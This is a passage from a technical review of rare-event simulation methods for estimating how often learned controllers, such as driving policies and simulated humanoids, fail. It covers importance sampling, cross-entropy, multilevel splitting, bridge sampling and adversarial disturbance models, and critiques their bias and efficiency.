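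Their results also show how a learned table can mislead. The method takes its estimate of μ from the table's entry for the starting state, which is not guaranteed to be unbiased after a finite number of steps. At a threshold of 25, the true probability is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵. Over 200 runs of 300,000 transitions each, step sizes from 0.2 to 0.9 gave the right answer, but a step size of 0.1 gave 4.15 × 10⁻²⁵, with a 95% confidence interval of less than 1% either side. The runs with that step size were all about 45% too high because the starting guess still affected the estimate. They agreed so closely that a tester who didn't know the true value could not have detected the error from the interval.

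The choice of what to learn also matters. Ahamed and colleagues tried the same approach on the mean time until a network of five queues reaches a threshold. The value of a state is then the expected time remaining, which is smaller near the threshold, so the rule steers the simulation away from the event. With a threshold of five customers, the simulation took an average of 2,384 transitions to reach it under ordinary conditions, 28 when the algorithm had learned failure probabilities, and 13.6 million when it had learned times. Calculating the mean time from the failure probability worked better in their experiments.

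The five-queue network also showed the limits of the table. With a threshold of 20 it has 42,505 states, and the method estimated a probability of 7.79 × 10⁻¹⁶ in just under two hours. With a threshold of 50 it has about 3.2 million, too many for the researchers to store in 2006. A modern computer could hold that table, but the simulation would still have to visit its entries often enough to learn them. Ahamed and colleagues regard the table as unavoidable for any method of this kind, since the zero-variance rule is defined by the values of all the states. They suggested function approximation as a remedy and left it to later work. (It was 2021 before Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, carried this update to continuous spaces.)

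### Changing only the rate of the rare event

The 2006 method also assumes that the tester knows every transition probability and can change each one. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered that hard to achieve in practice and asked for control of a single number. In their setting, a rare event such as a sudden gust happens with known probability ε at each step, whatever the policy does:

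p(s′ | s) = (1 − ε) · f(s′ | s) + ε · g(s′ | s).

The tester doesn't know f, the distribution of next states without the event, or g, the distribution with it, but can replace ε with another rate, ε̂. A step's weight is then ε/ε̂ if the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it doesn't.

To choose ε̂, they apply the single-step rule to all the event's transitions at once:

ε̂(s) = T(s) / [T(s) + U(s)],

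where T(s) is the part of the value of s that comes through the rare event and U(s) is the rest. The algorithm keeps running averages of both and adjusts ε̂ as it goes. Because f and g don't change, some variance remains. The value is also an expected discounted reward rather than a failure probability, so an event counts for more if it costs more.

This covers fewer kinds of failure than the 2006 method. For example, when a pendulum falls after several moderately strong twists, there is no single event whose rate the tester could raise.

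Frank and colleagues compared the two methods on small random systems with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step and a reward of about 10,000, against about 1 for an ordinary step. By the formula, the simulation should trigger the event on a little over a quarter of steps. The two methods' learning curves were nearly indistinguishable, although one controlled every transition and the other only ε̂. Both beat ordinary temporal-difference learning, the standard way of learning values from single transitions, even though it received 2,300 times as many simulated steps.

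### Replacing the table with a linear approximator

For larger problems, Frank and colleagues replaced the table with a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state:

v(s) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

The algorithm learns the coefficients θ. It also uses one rate ε̂ for the whole state space, since storing a rate for each state would again require a table with an entry for every state.

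They proved convergence in both cases. With a table, the estimates converge to the true values, and ε̂ converges to the rate given by the formula wherever that rate lies between the limits δ and 1 − δ. With the linear approximator, the estimates converge to those that ordinary temporal-difference learning would reach with the same features. If the features can't represent the true values, importance sampling may speed up convergence but won't remove the error.

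Function approximation also brings back the long product of weights. When states share coefficients, visiting one state more often than usual fits the coefficients to that state and makes the estimates for other states less accurate, which doesn't happen in a table. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying together all the weights since the start of the rollout, and this product can have a high variance. Frank and colleagues argue that the product is unnecessary if ordinary and rare states have no features in common.

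Frank and colleagues analyze bias and variance only for the tabular case. They treat the estimated transition probabilities and rewards as the true ones plus noise, and trace how that noise affects the values. If the rare event has probability ε, only about εN of N transitions sampled at the natural rate involve it, so most of the noise comes from that small group. Sampling the event more often reduces its noise and slightly increases the rest. The calculation needs a matrix with a row for every state, so it doesn't extend to function approximation, where states share a few coefficients. Frank and colleagues note that nobody had such an analysis for function approximation even in ordinary temporal-difference learning. Even for the tabular case, they argue only that variance should fall under simplifying assumptions, and they left measuring it to future work.

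The large experiment modeled a telecommunications network joining ten North American cities. A fixed policy started with nine links, just enough to connect the cities, and added capacity to any link that was 90% full. Each link broke about once in four years, and any break cut the network in two and brought heavy penalties. The approximator used 271 features that recorded which links existed, which were broken and how full each was. Each rollout lasted ten simulated years.

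The algorithm raised the daily probability of a break from 0.00896 to 0.155, so that each link failed about every 54 days. The published starting figure looks like an error, because nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days would give about 0.006. The algorithm's value estimate settled within 2,000 rollouts. The estimate from ordinary temporal-difference learning fluctuated widely and converged slowly, but reached the same value in longer runs.

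That is good evidence of faster learning, but the event isn't very rare. At either starting figure, a ten-year rollout would ordinarily include more than twenty days with a break. The advantage disappeared when the policy was learning too. Frank's (2009) thesis on the same work, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, reports almost identical learning curves with and without the adjusted rate. The learning policy built networks with spare routes, in which a broken link did little harm, so breaks had hardly any effect to learn about.

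### The price of a grid

A tester with a continuous problem could still use the 2006 method by dividing the state space into cells and giving each cell one entry. The 42,505 entries of the five-queue network would be plenty for the pendulum, allowing about 46 levels for both angle and speed at each of the 20 time steps. For the F-16's 13-dimensional state space, the same number of entries would allow two levels per dimension, and the 3.2 million entries that were too many in 2006 would allow three.

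Each cell also combines states with different chances of failing. If ten levels cover the pendulum's angles from −45 to 45 degrees, a rod at 37 degrees and one at 44 share an entry, though the second has almost fallen. In the queue, v more than doubles with each step up, and the rule uses such differences to choose its odds.

Worse, the correct entry for a cell now depends on the proposal q, because it is an average over the states that rollouts visit inside the cell, and changing q changes those states. Since the update no longer has a fixed target, the convergence proof doesn't apply, and the entry for the starting state can settle on a wrong value of μ. The tester can avoid this bias by using the table only to choose disturbances, then running the original simulator and weighting complete rollouts. The grid's errors then add variance to the estimate, and the weight is again a product with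 one factor for every time step.

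## Learning where failures lie before seeing any, 2018 to 2020

A failure predictor has to learn from failures, and a good policy rarely fails. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested would fall only two or three times in another 300,000 episodes, which is longer than its whole training. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found two ways around this shortage. They took failures from earlier, worse versions of the policy, or they replaced the yes-or-no failure signal with a graded score of how close a safe rollout came to failing.

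### Borrowing failures from weaker versions

A policy fails often early in training and rarely by the end, and the training program can log every starting state with its outcome. Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor on that log, which required no extra rollouts. The network's inputs are the starting state and two facts about the version of the policy that started there: how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the policy's actions. They discarded the earliest part of the log, when the policy failed all the time, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for a driving policy and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

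Their argument for why this should work starts from a simplified case. Suppose the failure probability splits into two factors,

v(s, θ) = g(s) · h(θ),

where g(s) says how difficult the starting state s is and h(θ) says how weak version θ of the policy is. If an early version fails a thousand times as often as the final one, each of its episodes supplies a thousand times as many failures from which to learn g. The final version's h remains hard to learn, but the tester can do without it. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant changes neither the ranking of the starting states nor a proposal built in proportion to the predictions, so only the shape of the predictor matters.

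Real policies don't factorise this neatly, but the approach requires only that starting states where a weak version of the policy is more likely to fail also tend to be riskier for a strong one.

### The square-root proposal

Here the tester controls only the starting state. Sampling starting states in proportion to p(s) · v(s), as the zero-variance rule does, is the wrong choice when the outcome is uncertain, and it can perform badly.

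The variance of one weighted rollout is

Σ p(s)² v(s) / q(s) − μ²,

and only the sum depends on the proposal q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² · Σ b² for any a and b. Setting a = p(s)√v(s) / √q(s) and b = √q(s), and using the fact that q adds up to 1, we get

[Σ p(s) √v(s)]² ≤ Σ p(s)² v(s) / q(s).

The left side doesn't contain q, so no proposal can push the sum below it. The two sides are equal when a is proportional to b, which means

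q(s) ∝ p(s) · √v(s).

If the starting state fully determines the outcome, v is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the formula reduces to the zero-variance proposal.

For example, suppose one starting state in 1,000 is hard and the policy fails from it 10% of the time. From all the others it fails once in 100,000 rollouts. Then μ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and hard starts cause 91% of the failures. For a typical relative error of 10%, plain Monte Carlo needs about 909,000 rollouts, sampling in proportion to p · v needs the same number, and the square-root proposal needs about 100,000. Sampling in proportion to p · v has exactly the variance of plain Monte Carlo whenever every starting state has some chance of failing, because the sum is μ in both cases.

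The p · v proposal does badly here because it uses 91% of its rollouts on hard starts. Easy starts are rarely sampled and almost never fail, but a failure from one carries 10,000 times the weight of a failure from a hard start. A test of 10,000 rollouts would usually give an estimate of about 10⁻⁴, missing the 9% of μ that comes from easy starts. In about one in 110 such tests, an easy start would fail and the estimate would be roughly eleven times too high. The square-root proposal uses 91% of its rollouts on easy starts, which reduces the ratio between the weights to 100.

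The algorithm that uses the proposal is short:

1. Draw a starting state from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √v̂(s), where v̂ is the learned predictor. Otherwise draw again.
3. Run the policy from the state you kept. If it fails, add 1/√v̂(s) to a running total.
4. After the last rollout, divide the total by the number of rollouts and multiply by the average of √v̂ over a large fresh sample of starting states.

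Steps 1, 2 and 4 require only evaluating the network, which takes little computation compared with running the simulator. Uesato and colleagues also let the tester replace the square root with another power. They suggest a larger power if the predictor's probabilities are too high, and a smaller one if they are too low.

### Finding failures and measuring them

To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 candidate starting conditions for the driving policy (each a race track shape) or 10,000 for the humanoid (each a standing pose), ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. They tested five trained agents on each problem, and the search figures below are medians over those agents. The last two rows give the number of rollouts needed to estimate μ to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

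| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, rollouts to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided search, rollouts to find a failure | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Plain Monte Carlo, rollouts to estimate μ | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided estimate, rollouts to estimate μ | 750 | 15,000 |

The time savings are smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For the humanoid, a random search takes 77 hours on average and the guided search 6 minutes. Including the 70 minutes of training, the guided procedure is 61 times faster.

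For estimating the failure rate, the guided method needs 14 times fewer rollouts in driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These savings are useful but far smaller than the factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding failures, because a search can use every rollout where the predictor is highest, while an estimate also has to cover the common starts from which failure is unlikely. At the median rates for the humanoid, the 510,000 plain rollouts would contain about five falls. A tester who only wanted to collect falls could have had about 450 in the 15,000 rollouts used for the guided estimate.

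Uesato and colleagues take the result as evidence that their proposal covers the failures well, because badly undersampled failures would make the variance very large. But agreement within a factor of three is too loose to show this, since an estimator that missed half of all failures would typically report μ/2. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples, a predictor that is too low in some region will often lead to an estimate that is too low. For the humanoid, they partly guard against this with a network that compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log and raises its prediction when none of them is close. They also suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside and trusting its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the testing required.

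Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a predictor on the training log. They then altered starting conditions step by step to raise the predicted risk, instead of picking the riskiest from a random batch. Across a parking task, a humanoid and a self-driving car, they found 50% more failures than with the earlier sampling method. But the altered conditions no longer come from a known distribution, so nobody could weight them to estimate μ.

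### Whether weak and strong versions fail alike

The approach depends on weak versions of a policy failing in ways that resemble the final version's failures, and Uesato and colleagues concede that it is insufficient if they don't. Some of the evidence on this comes from a comparison in their own experiments, where they re-ran the policy from every starting state that had led to failure in training, most recent first. On the humanoid, this found a failure after a median of 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed but far more than the predictor's 33. For one agent, none of the old failures recurred, because the policy had learned to handle those particular poses but not all similar ones.

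Earlier versions of a policy aren't always weaker. The failure rate measured across 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training didn't fall steadily, but rose and fell, and the last version wasn't a reliable choice. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, met the same problem in an independent trial on a controller that learned to brake a car before an obstacle. The predictor still found failures quickly, after an average of 6 episodes against 10,738 for random testing in a simple version of the task, and 36 against 22,252 in a version with slippery patches on the road. But its quality varied widely between training runs, which they blame on policies that don't improve steadily.

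They also fitted a mixture of bell curves to the logged failures and drew new tests from it. This took 4 episodes per failure on the slippery road and 3,991 on the simple road. Vardhan and Sztipanovits suggest that such a model does poorly when the logged failures lie far from those of the final policy. A predictor trained on both the failures and the successes in the same log did much better.

The most direct test is to take the logged starting states and run the finished policy from them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, did this for three agents while evaluating a new failure predictor. From their counts, about 60% of the old failures on a parking task now passed, as did 59% on a humanoid and 38% on a driving task. That looks bad for the assumption until one compares the old failures with the old successes:

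| | Old failures that fail again | Old successes that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

A start that failed in training is therefore about ten times as likely to fail again as one that passed, and almost ninety times as likely on the parking task. Some of the changes in outcome are noise, since Xu and colleagues ran each start once and chance affects the result. Predictors trained on the old outcomes also ranked the new ones about as well as the old. On the humanoid, the chance that *DreamTest*'s predictor scored a random failing start above a random passing one was 0.806 with the old outcomes and 0.802 with the new.

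This supports the assumption only in a mild case. The humanoid's failure rate was 7.0% in the log and 6.6% for the finished policy, and on the driving task it rose from 11.5% to 12.8%, so the logged versions were hardly weaker than the finished policies. A much harder question is whether difficulty carries over from a policy that fails one time in ten to one that fails one time in 100,000, and the evidence on that is still mainly the 2018 result. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tried to relax the assumption by learning a transformation of states and actions from each earlier system to the new one. In small grid worlds and driving scenarios, this could speed up the search for failures even when the systems failed in substantially different ways.

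### A threshold that moves

The other approach needs only a graded score, not a training log. In driving, this score is often the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speed and direction. A rollout in which it never drops below five seconds is safer than one in which it drops to half a second, even if neither ends in a crash. Let x be all the random inputs of a rollout, and let g(x) be a danger score that is higher for more dangerous rollouts, such as the negative of the shortest time to collision. The rollout counts as a failure if g(x) is at least a threshold γ.

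The cross-entropy method uses such a score to learn a proposal in rounds. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves with adjustable means, and looks for the member with the smallest KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are, in units of log probability) from the ideal proposal. This means fitting the family to failures, each weighted by p/q. At the start there are no failures, so the method fits the most dangerous rollouts it has, say the worst 10%, and uses their lowest score as a temporary threshold. Draws from the new proposal are more dangerous, so the next threshold is higher. The rounds continue until the temporary threshold reaches γ.

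Suppose the only random input is the strength of one gust, which follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails if the gust exceeds 5 standard deviations. That happens about once in 3.5 million rollouts. Here is what the method would do with a large sample per round, adjusting only the mean:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Temporary threshold | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
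| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

About 570 rollouts from the last proposal then give a typical error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 350 million for the same error. But if a gust of −5 also causes a failure, a single bell curve that has moved to 5.19 will almost never produce such a gust, and the estimate will settle near half of μ, as with the pendulum pushed only to the left.

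*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a much larger problem. Its simulator put a self-driving car among five others on a stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars. The random inputs had between 400 and 500 dimensions. They were the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 weights in the last layer of the network that drove the surrounding traffic, so the tester could change how the other drivers behaved as well as where they began. The researchers let the proposal shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01, to keep the importance weights numerically stable and the drivers realistic.

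One of the tested policies drove from laser range data, and the other also used a camera. Under the learned proposal, surrounding vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. For the laser policy, the proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous events as ordinary traffic and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. For the camera policy, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events.

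How many rollouts this saves depends on whether those used to learn the proposal are counted. For the laser policy, learning the proposal took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, and the comparison seems to leave out those 500,000. At the rarest threshold, the 100,000 rollouts from the learned proposal gave an estimate of 19.8 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 rollouts would have given a smaller standard error, about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The case for the learned proposal is stronger with the camera policy. Having already tuned the method, the researchers used only 20,000 rollouts to learn that proposal and 50,000 for the estimate.

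The estimates may also be too low. O'Kelly and colleagues report results at eight thresholds, four for each policy, and at seven of them the cross-entropy estimate is below the best plain Monte Carlo estimate. This is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the thresholds for each policy share the same rollouts. Most of the gaps are within sampling error, but two are about 2.5 standard errors wide. A proposal that samples some failure types and misses others would likely produce this pattern, and the cross-entropy method also underestimated failure probabilities in later experiments on control problems.

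### One small probability as a product of larger ones

Multilevel splitting uses a graded score without fitting a proposal at all. It sets a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = γ and writes the failure probability as a product:

μ = P(g ≥ L₁) · P(g ≥ L₂ given g ≥ L₁) · … · P(g ≥ γ given g ≥ L_{K−1}).

If the levels are chosen well, a probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes the product of six factors of 0.1, each easy to estimate by counting. With N independent samples at each level, the squared relative error is about 9/N for one factor and 54/N for all six. A typical error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

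The hard part is getting samples that are already past a level. The usual procedure keeps the rollouts that passed and copies them to replace those that didn't. It then varies the copies with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from a distribution through many small random moves. For the pendulum, the tester would take a surviving sequence of twenty torques, change it slightly and run the simulation again. If the new rollout falls short of the level, the tester rejects the change. Otherwise the tester accepts it with probability p(x′)/p(x), or always if the new sequence is more probable. After enough moves, the copies are spread over the rollouts past the level with the same relative probabilities as under p. The method therefore needs no importance weights, whose product could become extremely large over a long rollout. However, every move requires a simulation, which can raise the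 total to several times the 32,400.

Splitting dates from the 1950s. Versions that choose levels automatically came in the 2000s. Their names include subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats as one method. These versions set each level at a quantile of the current scores so that, for example, the most dangerous 10% of rollouts pass.

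All of these need a score that rises as a rollout approaches any kind of failure. If the tester scores the pendulum by how far it leans to the left, the first level discards every rollout that leans right, and the estimate leaves out rightward falls. Scoring by the size of the tilt fixes this. The problem is harder to fix when a failure gives no warning, such as when a sensor cuts out on an empty road. Uesato and colleagues ruled out both subset simulation and the cross-entropy method for their tests because they had only a binary signal, which doesn't show how close a rollout came to failing.

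The score also affects which kinds of failure are found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which makes a sideswipe look more dangerous than a front or rear crash. Many of the most dangerous events they found were sideswipes.

### What splitting does to bias

The product of the estimated factors is unbiased when the levels are fixed in advance. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) restates this result and adds that it generally fails in existing implementations for systems that evolve continuously. Adaptive levels make unbiasedness harder to guarantee because the same rollouts set a level and then estimate the probability of passing it. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the adaptive estimate is still unbiased if each replacement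 is a fresh, exact draw from the distribution past the level. For simulations that advance in steps, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, built an estimator that is unbiased for any score and any number of copies.

Neither theorem covers every program with that name. For example, making ten small moves from a copied rollout doesn't produce an independent, exact draw. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, note that the samples are dependent and that using too few at each level can make the estimate substantially inaccurate.

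A guarantee of no bias means only that the estimates are right on average, which can be little help to someone who runs the experiment once. Suppose the experiment uses fixed levels and 1,000 copies, and there are two failure types, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷. The score rises steadily toward the first type, but the second is surrounded by safe-looking inputs, and small moves from elsewhere never reach it. Nearly every experiment will then report about half of μ. In about one in 2,000, one of the first 1,000 draws will land on the isolated type, its copies will replace the others, and the estimate will be near 10⁻³, a thousand times too high. Averaged over many experiments, these estimates equal μ.

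In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used adaptive splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. They call the method unbiased and cite the idealised analysis, though their version relies on small moves. They say that the failure types it discovers depend on the number of samples and on how well those moves explore. In ten-second motorway simulations, OpenPilot crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of a collision about once in 10,000 runs, which they convert to once in 1,250 miles. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so the real rate could well be lower.

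Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10 for the rarest events. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a bell curve into a more complicated distribution. The transformation is invertible, so the probability of every sample can be calculated exactly. When the trained flow was used as the proposal distribution, the estimates for the most dangerous events had about a hundredth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo. This comparison does count the rollouts spent on splitting, so it is more convincing than the 2018 one.

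### Learned maps between levels

Splitting can fail badly when the dangerous inputs form a thin or crooked region, because most small moves step out of it. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, put learned transformations between the levels to deal with this. They first replaced the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At stage k, the method samples from a distribution proportional to

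p(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(0, γ − g(x))).

When β is 0, this is the ordinary distribution. As β grows, rollouts that don't fail become less likely, until almost all that remain are failures. Because the penalty changes smoothly, the sampler can use the gradient of the score, the direction in which danger rises fastest, to guide its next move.

The estimate of μ is again a product, now of the ratios between the total sizes of neighbouring distributions, and a last factor for the share of final samples that fail. To estimate one ratio, bridge sampling takes samples from both distributions and compares each with a third that lies between them, the square root of their product. This works well if the two overlap. Sinha and colleagues show that, with many samples and enough moves, the mean squared relative error is at most

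2KD / N,

where K is the number of stages, N is the number of samples and D, which is at least 1, grows as neighbouring distributions overlap less. With six stages and D = 2, a typical error of 10% takes at most 2,400 samples at each stage, and every one of those needs several moves.

The learned part reduces D. At each stage a normalizing flow learns an invertible map from the current samples to a standard bell curve. Two neighbouring distributions that hardly overlap can overlap almost completely once each has gone through its own map. An invertible map doesn't change the total size of a distribution, so the ratio stays the same, and a badly trained map leaves a larger error without shifting the quantity that the method estimates. It also gives the sampler a rounder space to move in. (The estimate isn't exactly unbiased, because each ratio is one average divided by another, but that bias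 disappears as N grows.)

The experiments compared four methods, each with the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. One was bridge sampling without the maps, so the last two columns below show what the learned component contributes. The figures are typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error. For the racing policies, they include only the variation among the estimates.

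| Problem | μ | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Bridge sampling, no maps | Bridge sampling, learned maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
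| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The mountain car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its controller is a neural network that other researchers had formally verified for a range of starting positions at zero speed, but with a small random starting speed it failed 16 times in a million. The failures occupy a very irregular region, and adaptive splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on this problem. The problem has only two random inputs, so the shape of the failure region can matter more than the number of dimensions. Splitting works well on the rocket problem, even though 100 numbers describe the wind during a landing. For the first rocket, the learned maps hardly improve on bridge sampling without them.

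The racing policies drive from images on tracks defined by 24 random numbers. Their simulator provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the scores and used its gradients instead. For these policies, the maps cut the error by at least half, to between 35% and 48%, which is still large. The two policies have almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer fails badly about 2.6 times as often. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from two million plain rollouts of each policy, which would contain only about 50 failures by AttentionAgentRacer and 19 by the other policy.

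## Learned disturbances in continuous state spaces, 2021 and 2022

The proposals of 2018 to 2020 fixed a rollout's random inputs before it began. These inputs were a starting pose, a race track, or one long list of numbers that determined all the random events in the run. Such a proposal can't adjust to what happens during the run. For the pendulum, a push to the right makes a fall more likely if the rod already leans right and less likely if it leans left, and the direction of the lean at step 15 isn't known until the first 14 torques have acted.

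The list also gets longer with the horizon. For the F-16, it would contain 1,200 numbers, six for each of 200 steps. A rule that uses the current state needs only to convert the 13 numbers describing the aircraft into the next six, however long the run. In 2021 and 2022, two research groups trained such rules for continuous problems and used them to estimate failure probabilities.

### The environment as an adversary

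Researchers call such a rule an adversary because it chooses disturbances that work against the policy. The idea came from the search for failures. The adversary in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) picks a disturbance at every step, but it is trained to find the single most likely route to a failure. Estimating μ requires a different training objective, because the adversary must produce all the routes to failure in their natural proportions.

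Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, 2020) pursued that objective by approximating a recursion like the one for v(s). To keep the problem small, they split each driving scene into pairs of the tested car and one other vehicle, solved each pair, and recombined the solutions. This found more failures than the baselines in scenes with two and with five vehicles. In physics, Rose, Mair and Garrahan (*A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, 2020) trained similar rules to make rare paths of random walkers common. Their approach requires the freedom to choose any state transition, which a driving simulator doesn't offer, since a tester can make another driver brake but can't put the car wherever it would be most dangerous.

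If the tester controls only the disturbance x, the single-step rule becomes

q*(x | s) = d(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to. The variance is zero only if s and x together fully determine s′. It therefore pays to choose disturbances that account for as much of the randomness as possible, and Corso and colleagues, in the pendulum paper, cite earlier work showing that the variance falls as the disturbances gain influence over the next state.

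### How Accelerated Policy Evaluation works

Xu and colleagues called their 2021 method Accelerated Policy Evaluation. After every time step, it makes the same two updates as the 2006 method, but with disturbances in place of state transitions. When disturbance x has moved the simulation from s to s′, the method first moves v(s) toward w · v(s′), where w = d(x | s) / q(x | s), and then resets the adversary's probability of x by the single-step rule. The tester no longer needs to know transition probabilities, only how likely each disturbance is. The problem is also smaller if the disturbance has fewer dimensions than the state, as in the lunar lander task, where the state has eight and the disturbance has two.

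In a continuous space, neither update works as written. The simulation almost never returns to exactly the same state, and changing a probability density at one point has no effect on what the adversary samples. Xu and colleagues therefore used a separate function approximator for each update.

A Gaussian process predicts failure. It stores visited states with their targets w · v(s′), and predicts v at a new state by combining those targets, giving nearby states the most influence. It also learns how quickly influence fades with distance along each dimension of the state. Xu and colleagues considered a deep neural network but worried that it would learn poorly from unbalanced data, with a few early crashes among thousands of safe steps, and would forget old examples as new ones arrived. The Gaussian process learns more from few examples, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number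 of stored points, so the program stops collecting points once it has enough. The program also refits the distance parameters less often than it adds points, because frequent refitting made the training unstable.

The method takes its estimate of μ from the predictor's value at the starting state, which is hard for a smooth interpolator to predict accurately. Just before a crash, v is close to 1, but at the start of the rarest task it is 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. An error of 10⁻⁵ would be negligible near the crash, but at the start it would make the estimate of μ about seven times its true value.

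A normalizing flow generates the disturbances. After each step, the method builds a target density by adding a narrow bell curve, centred on the disturbance just tried, to the flow's current density. It sizes the curve so that the density at that point matches the rule. For example, a disturbance that led to a state five times as risky should have five times its ordinary density. If the disturbance led to safety, the added curve is negative and lowers the density around that point. Storing a curve for every step would mean keeping thousands of them, so Xu and colleagues instead retrain the flow to approximate the latest target. Unlike a single bell curve, a flow can have several peaks, so it can represent more than one kind of dangerous disturbance.

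The actual program departs from this scheme. According to an appendix to an early version of the paper, updating the flow after every step made it fit the most recent state and ignore the others, and training was unstable because crashes were rare. The program instead updates the flow only after a rollout that ends in failure, and gives every step of that rollout a share of the reward for failing, with smaller shares for earlier steps. This speeds up learning but changes what the flow learns. If a disturbance raised the risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the scheme would make it 10 times as likely as usual. If that disturbance's share of the reward is 0.5, the program's target is (0.5 + 10⁻⁵)/10⁻⁶, or about 500,000 times as likely as usual. An adversary trained toward such targets will tend to repeat the crashes that have already happened, regardless of how often each kind would occur naturally.

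The adversary also needs a first failure to learn from. At μ = 1.70 × 10⁻⁶, an adversary that starts from the ordinary distribution would need about 590,000 rollouts to expect one crash. For this task, Xu and colleagues used a warm start, training the flow beforehand to match a distribution wider than the ordinary one and slightly skewed. They say the warm start's design may draw on domain knowledge. It's fairly easy to guess which driving is dangerous with one other car at an intersection, but a tester might have no idea which way to skew the distribution for an aircraft with six kinds of sensor error over 200 steps.

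### What the proof covers

Xu and colleagues prove that the predictor converges to the true failure probabilities and the adversary to the zero-variance rule when the states and actions are finite in number and a table stores their values. They use the 2006 argument, with the same conditions on the step sizes. The change to the weights only alters noise that averages to zero.

The early version of the paper also sketches an argument that a predictor using a function approximator settles near the true v. The argument divides the continuous space into small cells. It assumes that transition probabilities and predictions change smoothly from one cell to the next, and that the approximator's error at each update eventually stays below some bound. The predictor gets closer to v as the cells and the bound shrink. Xu and colleagues say that these assumptions are strong and not always met, and note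 that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, may fail to converge when it uses an approximator. Even where the assumptions hold, the result is of limited use for a rare failure because the bound is on the absolute error, and an error of 0.0001 is 59 times the failure probability at the intersection.

Frank, Mannor and Precup's linear method of 2008 also corrected for how often the steered simulation visits each state. Accelerated Policy Evaluation omits this correction and uses only the weight of the current step. This avoids a long product of weights, but the predictor fits best in the states to which the adversary steers the simulation. This probably matters less for a Gaussian process than for a linear formula, because each stored point mostly affects predictions near it.

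### The grid world

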